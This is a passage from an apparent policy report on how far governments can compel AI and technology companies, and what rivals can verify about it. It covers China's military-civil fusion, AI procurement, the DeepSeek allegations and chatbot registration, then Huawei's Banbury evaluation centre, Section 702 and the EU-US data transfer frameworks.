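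Beijing can probably impose a rule faster than Washington can and punish violations with fewer constraints. But a rival must also judge whether the government wants the rule kept, because it might secretly exempt a company or order it to break the rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival thinks there is a 70% chance that either government sincerely wants an agreed rule kept, and that no company complies if its government is insincere. If Chinese companies obey a sincere government 95% of the time and American ones 75%, the rival should expect compliance about 67% of the time in China and 53% in the United States. China loses this advantage if the rival's confidence in Beijing's sincerity falls below about 55% while its confidence in Washington's stays at 70%. An American official who already thinks the Party uses companies for espionage may put the chance that Beijing is sincere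 below 55%.

A new president can cancel American commitments, as Trump did with the 2023 reporting duty. But that cancellation was public, so China knew the duty had ended. If Beijing released a developer from a promise and Article 7 kept the release secret, Washington might not find out until it saw the model.

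## Military-civil fusion and compulsory registration of AI models in China

The National Intelligence Law gives Chinese agencies broad authority to demand help from companies, but outsiders cannot see how often the agencies use it. Two other channels of state access leave public records. The armed forces buy AI under a policy called military-civil fusion, and regulators make companies register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. These records suggest that the military pays for much of the AI it gets from companies, and that regulators use compulsion mainly to control what public chatbots produce.

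### A policy without a law of its own

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission under Xi to direct it. Officials now use the term less in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the goals.

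The policy works through several instruments:

- **Funds.** Governments invest in companies that can serve both markets. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. It later sold a combat drone to the military's Rocket Force.
- **Standards.** Agencies try to align civilian and military technical standards, so that a commercial product needs fewer changes before the army can use it.
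- **Procurement.** The armed forces have opened more contracts to civilian bidders and publish many of their tenders online.
- **Party bodies in firms.** Company law requires businesses to make room for Party organizations. In a private firm such a body can press managers to take military work, but the law does not put it in charge of business decisions.

None of this legally requires a company to supply the army. China has no general law on military-civil fusion, and a policy document does not by itself oblige a private firm to accept an order. Other laws do allow compulsion. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, for example, officials can requisition civilian resources once the state has ordered a mobilization, whereas the US Defense Production Act can be used without one.

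### The American account and its critics

In 2020, the US State Department described military-civil fusion as an aggressive strategy to remove the barriers between China's civilian companies and its military, partly by stealing foreign technology. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) calls it a "whole-of-society approach" that has sped up military modernization.

Congress has written a similar view into law. Under section 1260H of a 2021 defence act, the Pentagon lists "Chinese military companies", including contributors to military-civil fusion. In June 2026 the list grew from 134 entities to 188, and the additions included Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the label. A company can meet the legal definition by taking certain kinds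 of state technology support or by operating in a fusion enterprise zone, so a listing does not prove that it sold anything to the army.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American analysts of Chinese technology policy, argued in Defense One (2021) that the first Trump administration's "oft-hyperbolic messaging" had created myths about military-civil fusion. They accepted that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But the administration had tried to ban TikTok partly for being an "active" participant in fusion, and could produce little evidence of harm to national security. Kania's testimony to a congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), still called the policy a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with the United States and surpass it.

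The two accounts differ mainly on how far China has achieved its aims and how much choice companies have. The policy's design supports the critics on choice, since a government that could simply order private firms to arm it would have less need for subsidies and open tenders. But whether companies have a choice hardly matters to an American official deciding which chips to export, because a drone from a willing supplier is as dangerous as one from a supplier under orders.

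### What the military buys

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a subset by hand. The notices named 1,560 winning organizations. The study then examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts and sorted them by what they disclosed about their ownership.

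| Kind of supplier | Organizations with at least two contracts | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| "Nontraditional vendors", which report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. Eleven of the 15 organizations with the most awards were state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutions. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and other military electronics, led the state-owned firms with 90 contracts. The most successful nontraditional vendor was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. It won 20 contracts, including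 one for a speech-processing and translation system.

Civilian universities also took part. Tsinghua University won seven contracts, one of them for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian database of Chinese universities' defence ties had rated it "low risk".

Companies seem keen to get this work rather than forced to take it. Although most of the contracts were small, 3,789 organizations appeared as bidders. Winning a public tender can lead to subsidies and to more profitable contracts that are open only by invitation. The nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts on which the notices recorded a bid from them, almost the same share as state-owned firms. These win rates are overstated, because a notice lists only the three most competitive bids and so leaves out many losers.

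The public notices also exclude classified purchases, a set of contracts from early 2023 is missing, and just over a quarter of the notices give no price. The 2,090 that do give one add up to $535.5 million, less than three times the $200 million ceiling of a single Pentagon agreement with Anthropic. The Chinese military almost certainly spends far more on AI than this. The study's definition of ownership is weak because it relies on companies' own reports, and McFaul and colleagues expect many nontraditional vendors to have hidden or informal ties to the state.

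"AI-related" is also a broad category. It covers virtual reality, logistics systems and robots as well as language models, and most of the suppliers the study profiles make products like drones, sensors or simulation software. The notices are therefore better evidence about the defence industry than about China's frontier developers. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a companion study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. It found that the military was seeking AI for every domain of war, including tools to support commanders' decisions and to combine data from many sensors.

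The notices establish that the military buys a good deal of AI, but they don't rule out that it sometimes compels companies. They cannot show what happens when an officer approaches a company privately, or whether a company that declined would suffer for it.

### The state as investor, regulator and customer

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that the Chinese state steers private AI companies through often collaborative relationships. They examined 15 companies that the science ministry named national AI champions between 2017 and 2019. As of December 2024, the state's average stake in these companies was 6.17%, and it had no stake in ten of them, including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei.

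A small stake can still give the state influence and information. The state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, which held roughly 12% of iFlytek in 2021, nominates a director to iFlytek's board and a member of the committee that advises on strategy, major investments and research priorities. In some other companies, state entities hold "golden shares", stakes of about 1% that carry special rights, such as a veto over investments or executive appointments. A fund controlled by the internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba.

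Officials who regulate AI companies often offer them money or leniency instead of giving orders. Local governments compete to attract these companies with subsidies and cheap land, and sometimes let them operate before national rules exist. In 2022, Wuhan allowed Baidu to run driverless taxis commercially, although no national law settled who was liable for accidents. Companies also help write the rules. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, used a seat on a national advisory body to propose policies that would help self-driving cars.

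The contracts that Cheng and Lim read show how much the state can obtain as a customer. Yitu, a facial-recognition company, had to give a railway police bureau the source code and technical documents of the system it built for the bureau, keep no copies, and delete the data afterwards. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for Sichuan province made all the data the government's property. If Huawei failed to return the information and destroy its copies, it would owe 30% of the contract's value. In these cases the government obtained code and control over data through the terms of sale, without needing an intelligence law.

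Cheng and Lim use the contracts to dispute the common belief that the Chinese state freely gives companies surveillance data to train on. Two contracts are too few to settle the question, and Cheng and Lim concede that informal arrangements may exist. Their sample is also less useful for judging frontier AI because the ministry chose its champions before the recent wave of large language models, and DeepSeek is not among them.

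They suggest that low state ownership helps companies look independent and avoid foreign sanctions. If so, an American official has reason to discount a shareholder register that shows no state stake. The founders' political posts and the Party's presence may matter more, but they are harder to measure.

### The allegations about DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, attracted worldwide attention with a reasoning model that it said matched leading American ones. That June an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that the company was helping China's military and intelligence services, in a story NDTV carried as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

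| Allegation | Supporting evidence in the story | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek has "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations. | The official cited more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records of the military and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify them. | China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond. |
| It shares user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. | US lawmakers had concluded from DeepSeek's own privacy statements that Americans' data went to China through systems linked to China Mobile. | DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices. |
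| It has many restricted Nvidia H100 chips and sought more through shell companies. | Three other sources said it had obtained some H100s after the US ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that another company's chief executive had claimed. | Nvidia said its review indicated lawfully acquired H800 chips. DeepSeek did not answer. |

The procurement records are weak evidence that DeepSeek is helping the military, even though they contain many references to it. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a military supplier could build one into its product and name it in a bid without ever contacting the company. Suppose the records were certain to contain this many references if DeepSeek were helping the military, and 90% likely to if it were not. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that DeepSeek was helping should then raise that estimate only to about 53%.

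The official anticipated this objection, saying that the help went "above and beyond open-source access" and included technology services to military research institutions. But the official did not release an award notice naming DeepSeek as the winner or a record of its engineers' work, either of which would be much stronger support for the claim. The notices that McFaul and colleagues collected can neither confirm nor refute it, because they end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous.

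A second set of documents, which a US House committee on China had obtained from Nvidia, appeared in January 2026. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, cited them as evidence that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance, and wrote that this had helped improve models the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Nvidia's assistance does not establish that DeepSeek itself worked for the army. A military is quite likely to use a free model whether or not its developer works for it, and a Chinese official could find American models in the Pentagon's records just as easily.

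The first allegation describes voluntary cooperation. Only the claim about user data fits the common view that Chinese law compels firms to hand over what they hold, and the official did not say whether the authorities had demanded the data. The US government may have better evidence that it cannot publish. Without seeing it, outsiders can reasonably believe that Chinese forces use DeepSeek's models, but they have much less reason to believe that the company helps them.

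### Which AI services must register

China's registration rules apply to services for the public, whoever owns the company. The law firm Han Kun describes how the rules grew in stages in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Since March 2022, companies that use recommendation algorithms have had to file them and carry out a security assessment if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", meaning that it could influence public debate or help people organize. Rules in force since January 2023 extended the filing duty to software that generates text, voices or images, and to the companies that supply the technology.

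The Interim Measures for generative AI followed on August 15, 2023, and created the present system. A company now has to file twice, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. It files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. The service filing works roughly as follows:

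1. The company tests its service, or hires an outside assessor, against technical requirements that a national standards committee first issued in February 2024.
2. It sends the provincial office a security report, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its user agreement and its rules for labelling training data.
3. Officials review the file and put their own questions to the model.
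4. The central CAC completes the filing and adds the service to a public list.

The 2024 requirements name 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. If testers draw 1,000 of them at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden topics, and may refuse no more than 5% of those on a list of permitted ones. The last rule prevents a model from passing by refusing to discuss anything political.

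By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing, up from 748 at the end of 2025. Another 955 applications, up from 435, had completed a simpler local registration for products that call a model someone else has already filed. The October figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the 2025 figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are on the list, according to China Daily. The requirement also covers foreign companies' services. Apple extended its filing to tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

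A launched product has to display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. These numbers make it fairly easy for foreigners, as well as Chinese officials, to spot an unregistered public chatbot. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes no comparable list of models.

The state still has access after a provider files. Under the Interim Measures, officials inspecting a service can require the provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how the algorithm works. The provider must also give them technical help. These duties are legally binding, and CAISI has no power to impose similar ones, but they apply only to services that the measures cover.

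### Content rules and catastrophic risks

Recent changes have mostly extended the system to more kinds of services and content. Companies have had to label AI-generated material since September 2025, and the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. In July, rules on services that imitate human interaction came into force, and the regulator announced filings for seven services that run on phones, according to the law firm Merits & Tree in *人工智能月刊* (2026). By September and October, the regulator was also recording a filing for a service that imitates human interaction.

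Enforcement has followed the same priorities. Merits & Tree reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek were among the companies involved. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) classes the campaign as content moderation. So the regulator is willing to confront the country's leading developers, at least over content, which is some evidence that it could enforce a safety rule if it had one.

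The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model far stronger than anything on the market and use it for its own research without ever filing it. A model built only for the army would also be exempt. Chinese regulators see a public chatbot before its launch, but by then it is nearly finished and has its safeguards in place. CAISI, by contrast, often receives models with reduced safeguards.

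Catastrophic risks hardly appear in the required tests. A company's list of forbidden topics could well include making a weapon, but testing whether the model refuses such a question does not measure how much it could help a determined expert. A content test also would not reveal that a model can break into computer networks on its own. A framework that Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025 discusses loss of human control over AI and the help AI could give with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

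A general AI law could close these gaps. The Chinese business news outlet Caixin reported on November 4, 2026, that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a "fundamental and comprehensive" AI law and create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Because that life cycle includes training, the standards could apply to models before release. But Wang gave no date or text, and the standards could be voluntary.

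### What a foreign government can see

China compels more from AI companies than the US does, but mostly about a different subject. The worked example at the start assumed that a government with compelled access would detect 95% of violations. That may be a fair guess about China when the violation is forbidden political content in a public chatbot. Under the registration rules, the rate would be close to zero for dangerous models that developers keep in-house. Chinese officials might learn of such a model through a board seat, a contract or a private conversation, but not from any regular filing.

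The CAC's announcements list registered services but do not include the security reports or test results. A foreign government can therefore confirm that DeepSeek's chatbot went through registration, but cannot tell how the model performed or what the company had to change. Even if Beijing released a security report, an American official worried about bioweapons would find mostly evidence about political content, discrimination and privacy.

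A rival can learn more from public procurement notices about what the military buys than about what it demands from companies. Beijing may also become less willing to publish the notices as foreign researchers use them to propose sanctions. Testing open-weight models directly, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's in 2025, is more reliable, but it works only for models that developers choose to publish.

Finding no worrying projects in these sources would do little to reassure a rival about secret military work, because the most worrying projects are the least likely to appear there. The sources are more useful for correcting exaggerated beliefs, such as an American official's belief that every Chinese AI company works for the army under orders. If that were true, it would be hard to explain why the army advertises for suppliers and why so many companies bid.

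## Earlier tests of trust: Huawei in Britain and US cloud companies in Europe

Long before frontier AI, governments had to judge foreign technology companies by what their home states could compel them to do. Britain had to decide how far to trust China's Huawei with its phone networks. It decided to remove Huawei from 5G even though the company had let British evaluators study its source code for a decade. The European Union faced a similar decision about whether American cloud companies could hold Europeans' personal data. The United States kept its power to compel those companies but added limits and a way for Europeans to complain, which the EU has so far accepted.

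### The evaluation centre in Banbury

Huawei won its first large British contract, with BT, in 2005. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. The centre looked for security flaws in the products Huawei sold to British phone and broadband operators. Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid its costs.

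In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the lead in choosing the centre's senior managers, and set up an oversight board in 2014. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how this worked. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Officials also sat on it, as did representatives of BT and Vodafone. If the members could not agree, GCHQ decided.

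The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the centre removed recruits who failed the checks. Huawei's headquarters sent them source code for equipment in use or on order in Britain. The NCSC alone decided which products mattered to national security, and it wanted the centre to examine each of those products at least every two years.

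The centre seems to have been fairly independent, although Huawei owned it. The accountants Ernst & Young audited its independence every year at the British government's expense and found no major concerns. From 2012 the centre reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. But according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre once delayed giving Huawei the full details of a serious flaw so that Britain could protect its networks first.

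Huawei took a risk by accepting these terms, because a spy agency that learns about flaws in a product can exploit them in other countries. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of danger makes states refuse inspection. The danger was real enough, since documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA, GCHQ's closest American partner, had broken into Huawei's servers. Huawei presumably accepted the risk to keep selling to British operators.

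### What the evaluators found

In its 2016 and 2017 reports, the board told the government that the centre had provided assurance that risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Annual Report 2018*, the board lowered this to "limited assurance".

| Annual report | Product evaluations in the previous year | Matching code to products | Overall finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | Achieved for one of four pilot products | Limited assurance |
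| 2019 | 39 | Still impractical on a useful scale | Limited assurance, with no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | Achieved for eight product builds | Limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | Further progress, in line with expectations | Individual faults fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary files that a machine runs. An evaluator who reads the source code learns about the machine only if its binary came from that code. The usual test is to rebuild the product from the source and compare the result with what the company ships. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the centre usually could not do this. Some of the tools produced different results from the same code.

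Huawei's headquarters had also been extracting only part of the code from its repositories to send to the centre in Banbury. After the board raised the problem, Huawei delivered everything again by the end of 2017, three months early, and each new package contained more code than the old one. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, but the centre had been running for about seven years by then, and its evaluators had relied on incomplete packages for some of that time.

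Tests of AI models have a similar weakness, since a developer could submit one model and deploy another. A digital fingerprint of the weights would show whether two files are identical. It is harder to show that the company's servers run only the tested model.

The 2019 report contained the most serious criticism of quality. The NCSC had hoped for a broad improvement between two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, spread across four OpenSSL versions. The newer software contained only six copies, but it still appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. Programmers had also redefined functions with safe names to run unsafe code, so the product looked more secure to a reviewer than it was. Across all products, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities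 and other issues to operators in 2018.

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. The board was unimpressed because the company had made similar commitments since 2012 without discernible results. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei's fix introduced another major problem.

The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) went further, claiming that the 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no back doors, but the board had not confirmed this. Without matching the code to the products, its evaluators could not be sure they had read the code that was running. It is also hard to tell whether someone planted a flaw in a product that has hundreds of accidental ones.

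The reports were more credible than a normal official statement because they were public and all the board's members, including those from Huawei, agreed to them. When a company endorses harsh criticism of its own products, outsiders have good reason to believe it. Publishing the reports was also a form of onward disclosure, since any government could read the findings.

The reports did not necessarily comfort other governments. The Strategist's *Huawei* (2018), an Australian commentary, predicted that the 2018 report would not reassure people worried about Huawei's part in Australia's 5G network. A month later Australia excluded suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", a concern that better code would not have resolved.

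### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

On January 28, 2020, British ministers barred Huawei from the core of the 5G network and from sensitive sites, but allowed it to supply up to 35% of the rest. On July 14 they banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told MPs that the restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion.

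The NCSC's advice in January already cited the National Intelligence Law, under which China could order Huawei to act against Britain, as well as Chinese cyber attacks on Britain and Huawei's poor engineering. These concerns were enough for a cap but not for a ban. The main new factor behind the July ban was an American rule of May 15, which restricted Huawei's use of US technology to design and make chips. Dowden said that Britain could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of future Huawei 5G equipment.

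The sanctions mattered partly because they made Huawei's equipment harder to evaluate. Huawei had begun to replace American components after the US restricted exports to it in 2019. The board reported that the centre would need more hardware expertise to be equally confident in the redesigned products and might have to examine fewer of them. Britain would have had to start its evaluation again with unfamiliar equipment from a company whose engineering it already distrusted.

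The chip rule does not fully explain the ban. It applied to new chips, but Britain also ordered the removal of equipment it had already examined. That equipment would still have needed spare parts and support, however. The politics had also changed. Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March, American officials were pressing Britain for a ban, and China had just imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Ministers who wanted a ban for these reasons could have used the sanctions as a convenient technical justification. The oversight board had no input into either decision.

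The most likely explanation is that Britain tolerated Huawei only under strict limits because of Chinese law and Huawei's bad code, and stopped tolerating it because of the sanctions, which were backed by American pressure. There is no evidence in the record that the centre had caught Huawei obeying an order from Beijing.

### Did deep access offset the fear of compulsion?

For about ten years, the centre worked to a considerable extent. The NCSC maintained that it was the best way to manage the risk, and understood the defects well enough to tell Huawei how to repair equipment already in use. Without the centre, Britain would probably have had to choose much earlier between trusting Huawei blindly and excluding it.

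But reading code shows only what a product does now, and the fear was about what Beijing might order Huawei to do later, such as sending a harmful update years after a clean evaluation. Huawei offered other reassurances, including a legal opinion it commissioned from the law firm Zhong Lun and a 2019 proposal to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments. China did not change its law, so these assurances depended on the company defying its own state.

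The access also became less reliable once the commercial reason for it weakened. The board's *Annual Report 2021* noted that Huawei had been late in issuing the letter of authority that lets the centre operate independently, and that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine. Both problems appeared in the year Britain announced the ban. A developer that loses a foreign market could similarly lose interest in giving that country's evaluators access.

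### Section 702 and the PRISM disclosures

The American case began with compelled access. Congress enacted section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains the procedure:

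1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules in secret and can approve surveillance under them for up to a year.
3. The government directs communications companies to help. It does not need a separate court order for each target.
4. A company can challenge a directive in the same court. If it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt.

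The agencies need only expect to get foreign intelligence from a target, and do not have to suspect the target of wrongdoing. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published documents from Snowden about PRISM, an NSA program that collected data under section 702. The slides named nine companies or services, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, and described collection "directly from the servers". The companies denied giving the NSA direct access. Later official accounts supported their denial, describing a process in which the government sends a company identifiers such as email addresses and the company hands over the matching communications. This made little difference to European users, because the NSA could obtain their communications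 either way.

Secrecy weakened the companies' denials, as it would for a British company under a surveillance notice. They could not reveal how many orders they received. Several sued, and in January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let them publish the numbers in broad ranges. Yahoo had fought an order under an earlier law in 2008 and lost, after the government proposed fining it at least $250,000 a day. The public did not see most of the court papers until 2014. So an American company could resist in court, unlike the Chinese companies that Yang's lawyers described, but this could not reassure foreigners while it was secret.

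### What the EU's court required

EU law lets companies send personal data to another country freely if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. In 2000 the Commission approved a scheme called Safe Harbor, under which American companies promised to follow European privacy principles. After the PRISM disclosures, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook's promises could not protect his data from the NSA. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020.

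The court required the United States to provide protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but not to copy European law or stop compelling companies. This standard consisted of three tests, which the US tried to meet with an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022.

| Test | The court's objection | The 2022 order |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: does the surveillance go no further than it must? | In 2015 the court held that general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. | Surveillance must be necessary for an approved intelligence priority and serve one of 12 listed aims. |
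| Proportionality: does the law limit the intrusion to suit the aim? | In 2020 the court found that section 702 set no clear limits on surveillance of foreigners. | Agencies must weigh the priority against the effect on privacy, whatever the person's nationality. |
| Redress: can the person complain to an independent body with real power? | In 2020 the court found that the ombudsperson for complaints was not independent of the executive and could not bind the intelligence agencies. | A civil liberties official reviews the complaint first. A new Data Protection Review Court can then overrule that official and bind the agencies. |

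The order gave Europeans more than either earlier deal, but the redress is unusual. Complainants never learn whether the agencies collected anything about them. They are told only that either the review found no violation or the Review Court ordered a remedy. The court is also part of the executive branch, and the attorney general appoints its judges. Under its rules, the attorney general may remove them only for cause, but a president could change those rules without Congress.

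The Commission approved a third scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on July 10, 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing that the Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorization. The General Court dismissed the case on September 3, 2025, holding that the Review Court was independent enough and that review after bulk collection could suffice. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) notes that the court upheld the framework despite the two Schrems rulings.

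The General Court assessed the framework on the law and facts of July 2023, so it did not consider later changes. In January 2025, for example, Trump had removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the framework relies on to review the safeguards. This left the board with too few members to act as a body.

### The framework and section 702 today

The framework is still in force and has more than 3,700 participating organizations, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Latombe's appeal to the Court of Justice is pending. Microsoft has joined the case on the Commission's side, ServerNews (2026) reported.

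A second threat comes from Trump v. Slaughter, a 2026 US Supreme Court decision that upheld Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The framework relies on that agency to enforce companies' privacy promises, and the European Commission's approval of the framework refers to the agency's independence. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. The EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission for a review, and Schrems was preparing another challenge. The American official in charge of the framework saw no practical effect on the trade commission's role. A European Commission official said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial part of the framework, not government access to data. That is right about the ruling's direct effect, but the ruling gives Europeans another reason to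 doubt that American watchdogs can resist a president, and the Review Court has weaker legal protection than the trade commission had.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on an extension. McDaniel (2026) reported that even Republican leaders were worried about the president's choice of acting intelligence director. Collection continues because the surveillance court approved a year of it in March, and existing directives still bind the companies. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

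The administration wants Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described an effort to restore it through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority takes over and probably reforms it. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would restore the law. Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, argued that mass surveillance is too important to decide in a bill that Congress has to pass.

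The main reform under debate would do little for Europeans, because it would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications but not for those of foreigners. A complete lapse of section 702 could help them more, because the government would then generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. But two Republican senators have asked the administration to identify other ways of collecting the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order might involve the court less than section 702 did.

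An American AI company that stores foreign users' conversations with a chatbot probably counts as a communications provider under section 702, so the government could direct it to hand over a target's messages. But the law, like a British technical capability notice, would be a poor way to find out whether the company's models were dangerous.

### An agreement on acceptable compulsion

On December 14, 2022, the EU and the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by private companies. It covers access for law enforcement and national security. Under its seven principles, access should have a legal basis, pursue legitimate aims and require prior approval. Governments should also handle the data properly, be transparent about the rules, and provide oversight and redress.

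The declaration treats compelled access as normal and focuses on the controls around it, so the United States and Britain could both sign. China is not an OECD member, and its National Intelligence Law would be hard to reconcile with the principles on approval, oversight and redress, because it gives judges no role.

The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspectors. It is best read as a shared description of what the members say they already do. It can still be useful, because a government that departs from it has to explain itself to its allies. The declaration would reassure a rival only if the rival could see whether the signatories followed it.

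### What restored trust

The two disputes differed most in whether the company or its government had to change. Huawei opened its code to inspection, accepted GCHQ's control over appointments and promised billions for better engineering, but it could not limit what Beijing might demand. In the American case, the government accepted limits on its access to data and created a body to hear complaints, after the EU's court had twice rejected schemes that relied on the cloud companies' promises without stronger limits on the state.

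Europe also had more leverage over Washington than Britain had over Beijing. A ruling against data transfers threatened many American companies, which gave them a strong interest in reform. Britain could threaten Huawei's sales, but was unlikely to persuade China to rewrite a security law to protect them. Schrems and Latombe could also sue, so the Commission's wish to keep trade flowing was not enough to decide the outcome.

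Europe's continued use of American services is only limited evidence that the EU has regained trust. European companies kept sending data to America after both rulings, usually under standard contracts that the court had left standing. Many depend on American cloud services and have no easy substitute. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. European governments have kept buying from Microsoft since then, which is evidence of need at least as much as of confidence.

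The EU has also not verified that American agencies obey the 2022 order. Its officials can read the rules and hold periodic reviews with their American counterparts, but they cannot inspect the NSA's databases. Britain, by contrast, could examine Huawei's products closely in Banbury but had no protection against Chinese law that could compel the company to help the state. Neither case combined limits on the state with direct checks on the company, so neither can show how well the two would work together.

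### Allies are easier to reassure than rivals

A privacy dispute between allies is an easy test of trust. Many European governments receive intelligence from the United States, some of it collected under section 702, and run their own surveillance programs largely outside the EU court's jurisdiction. They wanted limits on the collection, but few wanted it to stop. China has no comparable interest in the success of American intelligence.

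Redress also works better for privacy violations than for dangerous AI capabilities. A court can order an agency to delete a person's emails if it collected them unlawfully, but a rival state that learns too late about a dangerous model has no such remedy. Even for privacy complaints, the Review Court is open only to people from countries that the attorney general has approved, which include the EU's members but not China.

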